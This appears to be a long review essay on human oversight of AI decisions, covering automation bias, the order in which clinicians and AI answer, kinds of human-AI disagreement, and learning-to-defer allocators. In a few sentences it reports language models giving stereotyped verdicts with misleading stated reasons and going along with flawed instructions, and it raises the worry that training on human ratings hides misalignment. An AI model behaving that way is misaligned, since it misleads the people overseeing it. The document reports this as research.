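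| The human is able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching a show on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian (2018) |
| The human has suitable intentions | Australian welfare staff issued automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

EDPS picked these cases as illustrations, so they show that each assumption can fail but not how often. Some fit only loosely; the exam advisers, for instance, were not operators who reviewed individual grades. But the cases show why giving someone a way to override a system is not enough. EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule, and intentions that suit the task. The Australian staff could overrule the system and understood it well enough, but management wanted speed.

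EDPS proposes a presumption of automation for systems whose users rely heavily on their recommendations. The organisation should treat such a system as if it were acting alone and add effective safeguards. This avoids part of the difficulty with VioGén. If officers keep nearly every risk level the system assigns, those levels need to be good enough to use without the officers' review, whatever their reasons for agreeing.

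EDPS also describes a method from baggage screening that could measure how closely people check an AI system's output. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener whether she caught them. A police force could similarly give officers invented case files with deliberately wrong risk levels. An officer who trusts the program for good reason should still catch many of the errors, while one who approves everything would catch none.

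### Who answers first

As another safeguard, EDPS suggests having the person record a judgment before seeing the system's. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compares this order with four alternatives, using diagnostic studies with 14 radiologists, 44 cardiology participants, 16 orthopaedists and 256 endoscopy participants. In the AI-first order, clinicians see the AI's answer together with the case. In the human-first order, they give an answer, see the AI's and then make a final decision. In what the paper calls displacement, the clinician never sees the AI's answer. If the clinician and the AI disagree, the case goes to a second clinician, who isn't told about the disagreement and whose judgment is final.

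| Arrangement | Knee MRI | Heart tracings (ECG) | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Human first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| Human alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

The AI-first order did better than the human-first order in both studies that compared them, which conflicts with the advice to let people answer first. Committing to an answer may make people less willing to abandon it, which would be consistent with clinicians keeping many wrong answers in the knee study. The result needs to be replicated, because the AI in the knee and ECG studies was simulated, and different people tried the two orders in the ECG study. The AI-first group in the ECG study scored 82% with an AI that was right only 70% of the time, so its members must have corrected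 many of the AI's errors, even though the other group scored only 54% unaided.

Recording the human's answer first is still useful because it provides the evidence missing from VioGén. An organisation could record the human's answer first in a random sample of cases and show the AI's answer immediately in the rest. It could then measure deference without slowing down or changing every decision.

Displacement did best in three of the four studies, but it gives neither the first human nor the AI the final say. The second clinician is an arbiter. Cabitza and colleagues estimate its accuracy from the clinicians' average accuracy, H, and the AI's, A:

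HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H.

The three terms cover the cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right, where only the AI is right and the second clinician agrees with it, and where only the first clinician is right and the second agrees with her. With H = 0.76 and A = 0.80, as in the knee study, the formula gives 87%. The formula assumes that the clinicians' and the AI's errors are independent. For endoscopy, the paper's prediction was 89% but the result was 85%, as one would expect if several people tend to misread the same videos.

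Displacement failed on the heart tracings because the second clinicians settled too few of the disagreements correctly. I calculate from the published accuracy and agreement rates that they settled only about half correctly and would have needed about 70% to match the AI. In the knee study, they settled about 78% correctly and needed only 56%. That gain required another reading of 32% of the scans, the share on which clinician and AI disagreed.

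Cabitza and colleagues simulated the displacement arrangement, which no clinic ran, by drawing clinicians and cases at random from recorded answers. They report that it was significantly better than every alternative in the knee and endoscopy studies, but they calculated its margin of error from the number of simulation runs, so more runs would shrink the margin even with no additional clinicians. The comparison is also not independent of the seven-study analysis by Campagner and colleagues. The two share some authors, and their knee and spinal results match.

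### The case for letting the AI decide

Letting a person overrule a more accurate AI seems likely to make decisions worse. The AI alone beat the clinicians alone in three of the four studies above, and in the 2024 meta-analysis, adding a human to a stronger AI reduced performance on average. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation automates a job because the machine does it better, then gives the operator what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", which is to check that the machine is doing the job well.

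Speed makes human oversight harder. A person who must approve every decision gives up much of the time that automation saves, and one who must react in seconds may not be ready, as in the Uber crash. People can still keep some authority over fast systems by setting the conditions under which a system must stop, or by reviewing a sample of its decisions later. EDPS points out that such a review comes too late for anyone already harmed.

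Accuracy is a reason to give the AI the final say only if the AI is more accurate than the best available combination of human and AI. The argument from accuracy usually compares the AI only with a person working alone. In each of the four studies, at least one arrangement that used both was more accurate than the AI alone.

Critics object that an AI system may lack facts that a person on the spot could discover. AlgorithmWatch describes a Spanish woman who was too frightened to tell the police more than that her husband had taken her car keys. He killed her the next day. A score based on a form reflects only the answers given, but an officer with the right training might have noticed her fear. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) offers experimental support for this objection from business advice. In the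 experiment, four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were given 30 management problems. Their advice improved after people cleared up ambiguities in the problems, especially in how well it kept to the stated constraints. Some models also went along with flawed instructions instead of challenging them.

These results are a reason to involve people, but not necessarily to give them the final say. A person could supply the missing facts and let the AI decide, which works if someone knows which facts are missing. The frightened woman's case is harder, because the officer would first have had to realise there was more to ask.

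People who no longer make decisions may gradually lose the skill to take over when the system fails. EDPS cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots relied on automation they understood poorly and could not cope when it failed. A single accident cannot show whether the pilots had lost their skills or had been poorly trained to begin with. Cabitza and colleagues rate the risk highest when AI replaces people altogether, but that rating is their own judgment rather than a measurement.

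Even so, their formula shows that a loss of skill could remove the clinic's reason for keeping a human arbiter. If the knee specialists' accuracy fell from 76% to 66% while the AI's stayed at 80%, the displacement arrangement's accuracy would drop from 87% to about 79%, slightly below the AI alone. Regular practice on cases with known answers might preserve people's skills without giving them the final say over real patients. Having the final say would not guarantee that they stayed skilled, since someone who approves every recommendation gets little practice.

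Another objection is that nobody answers for an error if the AI decides. No court can cross-examine a program, and a victim wants an explanation from someone who could have acted differently. But a human approver can give that explanation only if she had real control. Otherwise, as Zheng and colleagues warn, she may take the blame for results she could not have changed. In the Australian case, the staff who issued the debt notices were formally responsible for checking them, but blaming them alone would leave out the managers who set the targets. An organisation can accept responsibility for a system's decisions without having an employee approve each one.

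One objection to giving a human the final say concerns values, and better accuracy can't resolve it. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment service in which officials choose an algorithm to serve public goals and caseworkers make the final decision about each job seeker. If caseworkers can change any recommendation, the officials have no control over which goals the service pursues. The paper proves that even when caseworkers may change only a small share of the recommendations, officials who don't account for those changes can choose the wrong algorithm.

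When people can override an algorithm, the one with better recommendations can lead to worse final decisions. Suppose officials want as many as possible of 100 training places to go to the long-term unemployed. Algorithm A recommends 60 long-term unemployed people and algorithm B recommends 55. Caseworkers can change up to 10 recommendations and prefer applicants who seem likely to find work quickly. They replace 10 of the long-term unemployed people A recommended but only 2 of those B recommended, because they think B's group has better job prospects. The long-term unemployed therefore get 50 places with A and 53 with B.

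This can count against giving the human the final say if the officials' goals have public backing and the caseworkers' do not, or in favour of it if the officials chose badly and the caseworkers see the consequences. But human overseers do not reliably bring better values. EDPS reports field experiments in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals received recommendations from either an AI system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A caseworker and an algorithm may agree on a job seeker's chances of finding work and still disagree about whether she should get the training place.

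## What humans and AI systems disagree about

To settle that disagreement, an arbiter would have to decide what the training places are for, since better data on the job seeker's prospects would not end it. Other disputes end once someone supplies a single missing fact.

When a driver and a driving system can both steer a car, they may disagree about how to take a bend. The system might steer close to the inside kerb while the driver pulls the wheel towards the middle of the road. A passenger would notice only that they chose different paths, but a third party would need to know why they chose them to settle the disagreement.

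### Observation, interpretation and action

Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, divides conflicts between people and automated systems into conflicts of observation, interpretation and action. He writes mainly about industrial plants, but the division also applies to cars.

In an observation conflict, the human and the AI system detect different things. Suppose a driver sees a cyclist by the inside kerb, but low sun has blinded the system's camera. Further evidence, such as a radar reading that showed the cyclist, would settle the dispute.

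In an interpretation conflict, the human and the AI system detect the same thing but classify it differently. For example, a driver takes a grey object by the kerb for a rock, and the system classifies it as a plastic bag. More information would settle this dispute too, because both have separate categories for rocks and bags, and a closer look would show which it is.

An action conflict is a difference in what the two sides do. Suppose a driver and a driving system both identify a rock in the road, and the system brakes in its lane while the driver steers around it. If they disagree about whether the car can stop in time, its speed and braking distance will settle the matter. But if they agree that it can, and the driver just dislikes hard braking more than crossing the centre line, measurements can't settle their disagreement. A third party therefore can't tell from the actions alone what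 it would need to resolve the conflict.

Wen describes three ways a human and an AI system can come into conflict over an action. Typically, they observe different things, which leads them to different interpretations and then to different actions. The conflict can also start with the interpretation, or with the action itself, as when a driver sneezes and jerks the wheel. In that last case a third party has nothing to decide, because the driver doesn't want to follow the path she has just steered onto.

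### Faults and conflicts

A fault is something wrong with one side, such as a broken sensor or a human error, while a conflict is a difference between the two sides. Wen complains that people often overlook conflicts because faults mask them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down. The pilots tried to pull it up, and their struggle against the software was the conflict. A better sensor would have removed the cause, but the pilots would still have struggled to override the software if it had gone wrong for some other reason.

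For a single measured quantity, Wen gives the size of an observation conflict as

AI's reading − human's reading = (sensor fault + cyberattack) − (human error + sabotage).

Each term is the error that the cause adds to a correct reading. If the rock is 30 metres away, a misaligned sensor might add 5 metres and give 35, while the driver underestimates by 3 and gets 27, making the conflict 8 metres. But if the driver also overestimates by 5, both get 35 and the conflict is zero, although both would brake too late. Nobody would call an arbiter, as with the moles that both sides misjudged. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) warn of the same problem in hospitals in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. A doctor may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis because the AI system agrees with it.

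Under the formula, every difference in observation also counts as one side's error. But a driver may see over a hedge that blocks a working camera's view. A third party would then waste time looking for the faulty side, because the answer is to combine the two views.

Wen proposes a risk score that multiplies the probability of a conflict by its severity. He sets severity at e^d − 1, where d is the distance between the two sides' readings or actions. Severity therefore depends heavily on the unit of distance. A gap of one metre has a severity of about 1.7, but the same gap entered as 100 centimetres has a severity of about 10⁴³. Without a common scale, a third party can't use the score to decide which conflicts to take first.

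He also suggests having a human outside the human–AI system settle conflicts immediately. That might work in a plant where a tank takes an hour to fill. But a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so nobody outside the car could study the bend and decide in time.

### Different descriptions of the same road

The driver and the system could agree that the grey object was a rock because they used the same categories. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) consider what happens when two sides use different categories. They distinguish divergence, a difference in judgments about something, from misalignment, a difference in how the two sides represent it.

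Divergence is easy to measure. If one side puts the probability that the inside lane is open at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, they diverge by 0.6. To measure misalignment, researchers typically collect each side's similarity ratings for many pairs of things and compare the patterns. A driver might rate a plastic bag as similar to a heap of leaves because a car can safely run over both, while an image classifier might rate it as similar to a rock because the two have the same shape and colour.

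Two sides can be badly misaligned and still give the same answers. Oktar and colleagues point out that early sun-centred and earth-centred models made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. In the same way, a driver and an automated driving system may steer alike for months on roads with clear lane markings.

Now suppose there are roadworks on the bend. The old white lines run along the inside, and a row of cones leads towards the middle of the road. The driver and the system both detect the lines and the cones, but the system represents the lane as the space between the lines, while the driver represents it as the space the road crew has left open. A shared description of the lane would help, but sharper pictures of the lines wouldn't. The traffic rules may supply that description by stating that cones override painted lines. Once the driver and the system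 both use it, they have no reason to choose different paths.

More data can even increase the disagreement between misaligned parties. Suppose each side starts at 50% on whether the inside lane is open, and a navigation service reports that it is. The system assumes the service is right 80% of the time, while the driver believes its reports for this road are usually out of date and right only 20% of the time. After one report, the system is at 80% and the driver at 20%. After a second, independent report that the lane is open, they are at about 94% and 6%. Both have updated correctly, given their assumptions about the service. Oktar and colleagues conclude that a third party should look for evidence that distinguishes between the two representations. In this example, that evidence would be the service's record on this road.

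Finding misalignment takes more than one disputed case. A third party could show the system many pictures of bends with and without the cones, and check whether its path changes. Asking the system for its reasons is less reliable. Oktar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which language models had to pick the guilty character in ambiguous stories. The models tended to pick whichever suspect fitted a racial or gender stereotype, and gave irrelevant details of the story as their reasons.

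Oktar and colleagues also worry about training AI systems on human ratings of their answers. This training rewards answers close to what people would have said, so it reduces divergence, but it may leave the underlying representations unchanged. If so, a third party that waits for disagreements would get less warning of misalignment. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test how often this happens.

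### Tools and teammates

The disputes described so far are about the road, but a driver may also object to being corrected at all. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that the kind of conflict depends on the person's mental model of the AI, meaning their beliefs about what it is and how it works.

A person who sees the AI as a tool treats a disagreement with it as a technical question. Matthews and colleagues illustrate this with the Brunswik Lens Model, which describes a judgment as a weighted sum of cues and compares the weights people use with how well each cue predicts the outcome. Suppose the driver and the system rate the risk of skidding from 0 to 10 and take the wider path through the bend if the rating is above 5. On this morning, the cold scores 2 and the wet road scores 9.

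| | Weight on cold | Weight on wetness | Risk of skidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Driver | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Best weights from past skids | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The record of past skids would settle this dispute in favour of the wider path. Without that record, averaging the two sets of weights would give 5.15 and lead to the same path. But averaging can be unsafe. For example, if one side wants to pass to the left of a rock and the other to the right, the average path runs into the rock.

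A person who sees the AI as a teammate may instead explain the disagreement in terms of motives and roles. The driver might feel that the system is treating her as incompetent or taking over her job. Skid records wouldn't resolve that complaint, but a shared description of each side's role might. For example, she might learn that the system corrects everyone's steering within half a metre of the kerb. If she objects to that division of roles, someone with the authority to change it has to decide.

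Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary, and its parts have very different amounts of support.

| Part of the theory | Support |
|---|---|
| Humanlike speech and appearance encourage people to see a system as a teammate | A large body of research |
| Trust in a tool depends on how well it performs | Long-standing research on automation, most of which did not separate kinds of trust |
| Seeing the AI as a teammate makes people reason in stories and take disagreements personally | Conjecture, with little direct evidence |
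| Trust in the AI's sincerity and good intentions helps to resolve such disagreements | Extrapolation from conflicts between people |

In one of the group's own experiments, participants judged the threat in simulated city scenes with a robot partner that usually disagreed with them. Some could question the robot in a scripted dialogue, and in one condition they also heard "inner speech", a spoken account of how it had reached its answer. Others received only a single explanation or a statement of good intent. The researchers expected dialogue and inner speech to increase trust and willingness to compromise, but both measures declined.

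Matthews and colleagues suggest that the extra talk made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate. This explanation fits their theory, but they proposed it after the fact, and participants may simply have found the scripted arguments weak. Inner speech has had good effects in other studies, where people and a physical robot had little to disagree about. The experiment still gives mediators reason for caution, because getting an AI system to explain itself at length may make a dispute harder to resolve.

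A humanlike manner is not always a drawback. In an air-traffic control simulation that Matthews and colleagues cite, people were more likely to accept recommendations from artificial agents that were more humanlike but lower in rank. Perhaps people mind an AI colleague less when it doesn't act as their superior.

### How conflict affects aversion to AI

*Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026) reports an experiment with 432 employees. The experiment compared low with high conflict between the employee's judgment and the AI's recommendation, AI as a cooperator with AI as a competitor, and critical with non-critical decisions.

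More conflict produced more cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that clash. Employees with more dissonance had less epistemic motivation (the wish to understand the matter) and less social motivation (roughly, the wish to cooperate), and they were more averse to AI. In critical decisions, conflict caused more dissonance when employees saw the AI as a competitor than when they saw it as a partner. In non-critical decisions, how they saw the AI made little difference.

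The experiment gives better evidence that conflict causes dissonance than that dissonance causes aversion to AI. The researchers could vary the conflict but could not vary dissonance directly, so people prone to dissonance may also be averse to AI for other reasons. Aversion is also not always a mistake, since it is sensible to avoid an AI system that is often wrong.

*Cooperator or Competitor?* (Ansari, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the same researchers, reports two experiments with 759 participants. Competitive conflicts again caused more dissonance than cooperative ones, especially when the AI was highly capable. In cooperative conflicts, a faster and more confident AI reduced dissonance. In competitive conflicts, speed increased dissonance when the decision was critical, and confidence increased it when the decision was not critical. Improving an AI system could therefore increase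 resistance among people who see it as a rival.

Both works support the general idea that people react to the same disagreement differently depending on how they see the AI. But they compare AI seen as a partner with AI seen as a rival, so they don't test whether tools and teammates provoke different kinds of conflict. In the car example, the driver might work for a taxi company that plans to replace her with the system. Even if facts about the bend settled which path is safer, she could still be unwilling to use the system the next day. An arbiter who rules on steering can't settle her dispute with her employer over whether she keeps her job.

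### Disagreements about values

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical care robot whose user refuses her medicine. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal, and preventing harm is a reason to give her the medicine anyway. Suppose everyone agrees that skipping the dose raises her risk of a hospital stay from 2% to 5%. A better estimate, such as 4.8%, wouldn't settle whether she should be allowed to take that risk.

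The facts still matter to some extent, because refusing insulin can seriously harm someone with diabetes, while refusing a vitamin tablet usually does little harm. If skipping the dose carried no risk, the two principles would no longer conflict. But as long as some risk remains, somebody has to decide how much weight to give it.

Townsend and colleagues leave that choice to people and have the robot carry it out. Stakeholders, who may include ethicists, medical experts and members of the public, write rules of the form "when A then B unless C". For example, when the user refuses a non-critical medicine, the robot does not give it, unless she has refused a set number of times, in which case the robot reports the refusals to a human supervisor. To encourage fairness, the stakeholders imagine that they don't know which position they will occupy, a device from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone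 who might turn out to be the patient has a reason to take the patient's autonomy seriously.

The method can't guarantee that the stakeholders have thought of every exception. Townsend and colleagues admit that a fixed ranking can also go wrong, because preventing a trivial harm may not justify a serious intrusion on someone's freedom. They do not claim that the choices people make this way are morally correct.

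Suppose the driver is alone in the car and wants to take the bend on a faster path. She and the system agree that this raises the chance of leaving the road from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. She accepts the risk, but the manufacturer has set the system to block the faster path. Ending this dispute requires a legitimate choice between safety and autonomy, which measurements of the bend cannot provide. The resulting rule might be "when the driver chooses a faster path, allow it unless another road user is near", since a cyclist, for example, has not agreed to the extra risk. For the choice to be legitimate, it must also be settled whether the driver, the manufacturer or a legislature may write that rule.

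Real disputes can mix several kinds of disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The doctor may have evidence the system lacks, such as seeing that the patient is stable and hearing about bad experiences with the drugs. Or they may have the same evidence but weigh the history of bleeding differently. Their recommendations may also guard against different dangers, the system's against the clot and the doctor's against bleeding.

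Pozzi and colleagues therefore reject any rule that the doctor should always defer to the AI, always overrule it or always call a second doctor. A second doctor takes time the patient may not have, and might recommend a third treatment. The first doctor could also choose a short course of blood thinners, a compromise that an arbiter limited to the two original answers could not recommend.

Working out the source of each disagreement takes time, and an emergency doctor may need a rule she can apply at once. For example, a hospital could have a second doctor check the scan when the dispute is about whether there is a clot, and ask the patient when it is about how much bleeding risk to accept.

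## Deciding in advance who takes each case

A hospital can avoid such disputes by using an allocator, which assigns each case to either the program or the dermatologist to decide alone. When a photograph of a mole arrives, the allocator estimates how likely each is to misjudge it, then chooses between them based on those estimates and the cost of the dermatologist's time.

### When to defer to the expert

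Learning to defer is the most developed method for building allocators. Its formal setting has a classifier, which gives an answer for each case; an expert, who could answer the same question; and a deferral rule r, which equals 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the classifier keeps it. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, write the total to minimise as

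average of [(1 − r) × classifier's loss + r × expert's loss] + c × (share of cases deferred).

The loss measures how bad an answer is. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The penalty for asking the expert once is c, in the same units. If c is 0.05, or five percentage points, the clinic is willing to consult the expert up to 20 times to prevent one error.

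When the classifier is fixed, the best rule follows from considering each case separately. Keeping the case costs the classifier's expected loss, while deferring costs the expert's expected loss plus c. The allocator should therefore defer when

classifier's expected loss − expert's expected loss ≥ c.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose work in 1957 and 1970 showed when a classifier should decline to answer. The table below applies it to 100 invented moles, with c set at five points.

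| Moles | Program's error | Dermatologist's error | Difference | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 15% | −5 points | Program |
| 30 | 18% | 15% | 3 points | Program |
| 20 | 30% | 15% | 15 points | Dermatologist |

The program decides the middle 30 moles even though the dermatologist is three points better at them, because consulting her on those moles would cost as much as 1.5 errors and prevent only 0.9. With this division, the clinic can expect 13.4 errors, compared with 12.5 if the dermatologist also decided the middle 30, 15 if she decided every mole, and 16.4 if the program did.

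If the formula leaves out the expert's loss, the result is learning to reject, in which the program passes on the cases it is unsure about, whoever receives them. This goes wrong when the same cases are hard for both the program and the expert. Suppose the program misjudges 30% of blurred photographs and the dermatologist misjudges 40%. A rule based on the program's confidence would send her those photographs and increase errors. Soen and colleagues note that such rules can fail when the experts are specialists.

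Even Chow's rule relies on expected errors for moles of a given type, so an allocator usually falls short of the perfect chooser.

### Training the rule

A clinic doesn't know the true error rates, so a program has to learn the rule from past cases, each with the photograph, the biopsy result and the dermatologist's answer. Developers usually train a model by adjusting its settings in small steps that reduce the loss, but this doesn't work when the loss is a plain count of errors. A tiny change in the settings normally doesn't change who judges each mole or what answer it gets, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust. Developers therefore minimise a substitute that changes smoothly with the settings, called a surrogate loss.

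Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed an influential surrogate in 2020, and Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain how it works. The classifier gets an extra output, "defer", alongside its possible diagnoses, and a formula turns all the outputs into shares that add up to 1. The surrogate loss for one past case is

−log(share of the correct diagnosis) − log(share of "defer"), with the second term counted only if the expert was right.

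Training therefore raises the share of the correct diagnosis in every case, and also raises the share of "defer" when the expert got the case right. With unlimited data, the shares become proportional to the chance that each diagnosis is correct and the chance that the expert is right. Suppose that a mole has a 70% chance of being melanoma and that the dermatologist is right 85% of the time. Dividing the weights for melanoma (0.70), harmless (0.30) and "defer" (0.85) by their sum, 1.85, gives shares of 38%, 16% and 46%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the program leaves the diagnosis to the dermatologist. If the chance of melanoma is 90% and the dermatologist's accuracy is unchanged, the shares are 49%, 5% and 46%, and the program diagnoses melanoma itself. Chow's rule gives the same decisions when there is no penalty for asking the expert.

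A surrogate loss is Bayes consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the real loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for a closely related surrogate. If training ends with the surrogate u above its minimum, the real loss is at most 2√(C₀u) above its own minimum, where C₀ is the largest possible loss on a single case. With C₀ = 1, u = 0.0001 guarantees a real loss within 0.02 of the minimum. If u = 0.01, the guarantee is only within 0.2, which would be useless to a clinic whose program has an error rate of 16%.

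Without consistency, training can settle on the wrong decision even with unlimited data. Montreuil and colleagues give an example that we can translate to the clinic. The allocator chooses between two dermatologists, Ahmed and Brandt, and decides whether to buy an extra scan for the one it chooses. Counting errors and fees together, Ahmed costs 0.10 without the scan and 0.90 with it, while Brandt costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is Ahmed without the scan. But one plausible surrogate multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of scan, and ends up ranking each dermatologist by

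2 × √(cost without scan × cost with scan).

This gives 0.60 for Ahmed and 0.40 for Brandt, so the allocator chooses Brandt. The scan has changed the choice of dermatologist, even though nobody should buy it.

Consistency is still a limited guarantee, because it assumes that the model can represent any pattern. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, discusses a further property called realizable H-consistency. If the models a developer is considering include one that makes no errors when combined with the right deferral rule, a surrogate with this property will lead training to such a combination. Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the 2020 surrogate and an alternative from 2022 both lack the property. Mao proves that some surrogates for training the rule after the classifier have it, provided that the cost of deferring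 is constant.

Consistency also does not indicate how many records training will need. Montreuil and colleagues cite findings that some consistent surrogates underfit, meaning the trained model misses patterns in the data.

### Built-in and separate allocators

A "defer" output is built into the classifier, so it doesn't count as a third party. The alternative is to put the deferral rule in a separate program. Mao traces the argument for a separate rule to 2016 work by Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri, who argued that a threshold on the classifier's own confidence is generally not the best rule unless the classifier is already as good as possible. A separate rule can use features that the classifier's confidence doesn't reflect. For example, it can defer cases involving a type of mole that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

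Even when the allocator is a separate program, the classifier can depend on it. If developers train the allocation rule and the classifier together, the classifier can end up poor at the cases that go to the human. It might become very good at judging ordinary moles but poor at judging moles covered by hair, because the dermatologist takes those. If the clinic stopped using the allocator, the classifier would be unfit to judge some patients. If developers train the rule after the classifier, the classifier doesn't change and works equally well without the allocator.

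| Allocator | What remains if the clinic removes it | Third party? |
|---|---|---|
| "Defer" output in the classifier | A classifier without one of its outputs | No |
| Separate rule, trained with the classifier | A classifier that may be poor at the cases it used to pass on | Only partly |
| Separate rule, trained afterwards | The same classifier as before | Yes |

Training the rule afterwards also avoids retraining the model, which Soen and colleagues point out can be too expensive when the model is large. In their experiments, a rule of this kind still performed well when they changed the share of cases deferred without retraining the rule.

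Even then, whoever sets c strongly influences the result. If the company that sells the program sets c at 20 points, all 100 moles in the earlier example stay with the program, because the largest difference is 15 points. A clinic that wants an independent allocator therefore needs to set c itself.

### Rules that people write

People can also write the allocation rule themselves. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, studied this approach in content moderation, where volunteers can't read every comment. In conditional delegation, people decide before the AI goes into use which kinds of cases they trust it on, and it may act only on those. A moderator might look through comments that contain the word "you" and find that the model can distinguish personal attacks from ordinary conversation. The rule would then be to report any comment that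 contains "you" and that the model classifies as toxic.

In the experiment, 240 crowdworkers each wrote at least ten keyword rules. One group wrote ordinary rules that reported every comment containing the keyword, as many moderators already do. The other groups wrote rules for when to trust the model, and some also saw explanations of its predictions. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

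The results depended on how similar the comments were to the model's training data. On Wikipedia comments, which were similar, the delegation rules were more precise than either the model alone or the ordinary keyword rules. On Reddit comments, they were more precise than the model alone but not more precise than the ordinary rules. Explanations helped people write rules faster but didn't make the rules better. On Reddit, people who saw a list of the words that most influenced the model did worse than those who wrote ordinary rules. The list included a swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly, and many participants chose it.

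The weaker result on Reddit matters because people most need to limit what a model does when the data is unfamiliar. The experiment also left out half of an allocator's job, because nobody reviewed the comments that fell outside the rules. It provides little evidence about how many toxic comments a moderation team would miss or how much work the team would save.

### Keeping the rule fixed while both sides learn

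Keyword rules stay the same until somebody rewrites them, which can be an advantage when the human and the AI system are both still learning. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) analyses this situation mathematically. In a bandit problem, a learner sees how well its chosen action worked but not how well the others would have. In the paper's model, the machine makes a recommendation in each round, and the human combines it with private information and chooses an action. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1.

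Each side has a set of policies, or ways of deciding, and neither knows the other's set. Their regret is the total reward they lose compared with the best pair of policies. In the worst case, regret grows at least in proportion to √(TN₁), where T is the number of rounds and N₁ is the number of policies the machine could use. In that case, the machine can do little better than try its policies one at a time.

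Learning becomes much easier if a fixed rule gives every decision to one side or the other. With K possible actions, R possible recommendations and at most N policies on each side, the regret is no more than

√(8T × max(K, R) × ln N).

Suppose there are 10,000 patients, two treatments, three possible recommendations (either treatment or "you decide") and 1,000 policies on each side. With a fixed rule for who decides, the bound on the loss is about 1,290, or 13% of the most that the two sides could lose. Without a fixed rule, Bordt and von Luxburg's best strategy has the human tell the machine which policy to use. Its bound is about 23,500, which guarantees nothing because the two sides can lose at most 10,000.

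A fixed rule helps each side learn from its own cases. The dermatologist's results on her moles don't depend on how the program handles the others. But if the allocation keeps changing, the program may appear to improve only because it now receives easier moles. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore require the allocation rule to stay fixed while the two sides are learning. Learning to defer meets the mathematical condition by assuming instead that the human never changes.

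These are worst-case bounds for perfectly rational learners, so they don't predict how quickly real doctors would learn. They also compare the two sides only with the best policies that the fixed rule allows. If the rule sends blurred photographs to the wrong side, the clinic will get poor decisions even if both sides learn efficiently. A clinic could keep its rule fixed for several months, revise it using the results, and then keep the new rule fixed for another period.

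### Too little information about the expert

The expert's expected error is often the hardest number to obtain. If a dermatologist has misjudged 3 of 20 past moles of a certain type, her estimated error rate is 15%, with a standard error of about eight points. If asking her is justified only when her error rate is at least five points lower than the AI's, this estimate is too imprecise to support many decisions. Reducing the standard error to two points would take about 320 moles of that type, each with her answer and a biopsy result.

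*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that needs fewer expert answers. Standard methods for several experts require an answer from every expert on every training case. The new method selects one expert at random for each case, and is more likely to request that expert's answer when the remaining candidate deferral rules differ more in how they score the expert. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries.

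The savings may not carry over to a clinic. The paper is mainly about AI models that are expensive to run, and its theoretical estimate of the savings assumes that at least one expert is right on every case. Moles that everyone misjudges would violate that assumption. The method also saves answers only during training, so the dermatologist would see just as many patients afterwards.

Records can also lack some of the information that an expert would have in practice. Suppose that a clinic has the dermatologist's answers from ordinary photographs of all its past moles, but magnified images of only a few. Montreuil and colleagues' method uses the complete part of the records to improve estimates for the incomplete part. If she misjudges 20% of moles from the photograph, the magnified image might leave her with a 40% error rate on those moles and a 5% error rate on the rest. Her overall error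 rate with the magnified image is then

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12%.

The clinic can estimate the 20% from all its records and needs the magnified images only for the other two rates. In tests on fact-checking and on data with sensitive personal features, training with only some of the extra information usually did better than buying all of it for fewer records at the same total cost.

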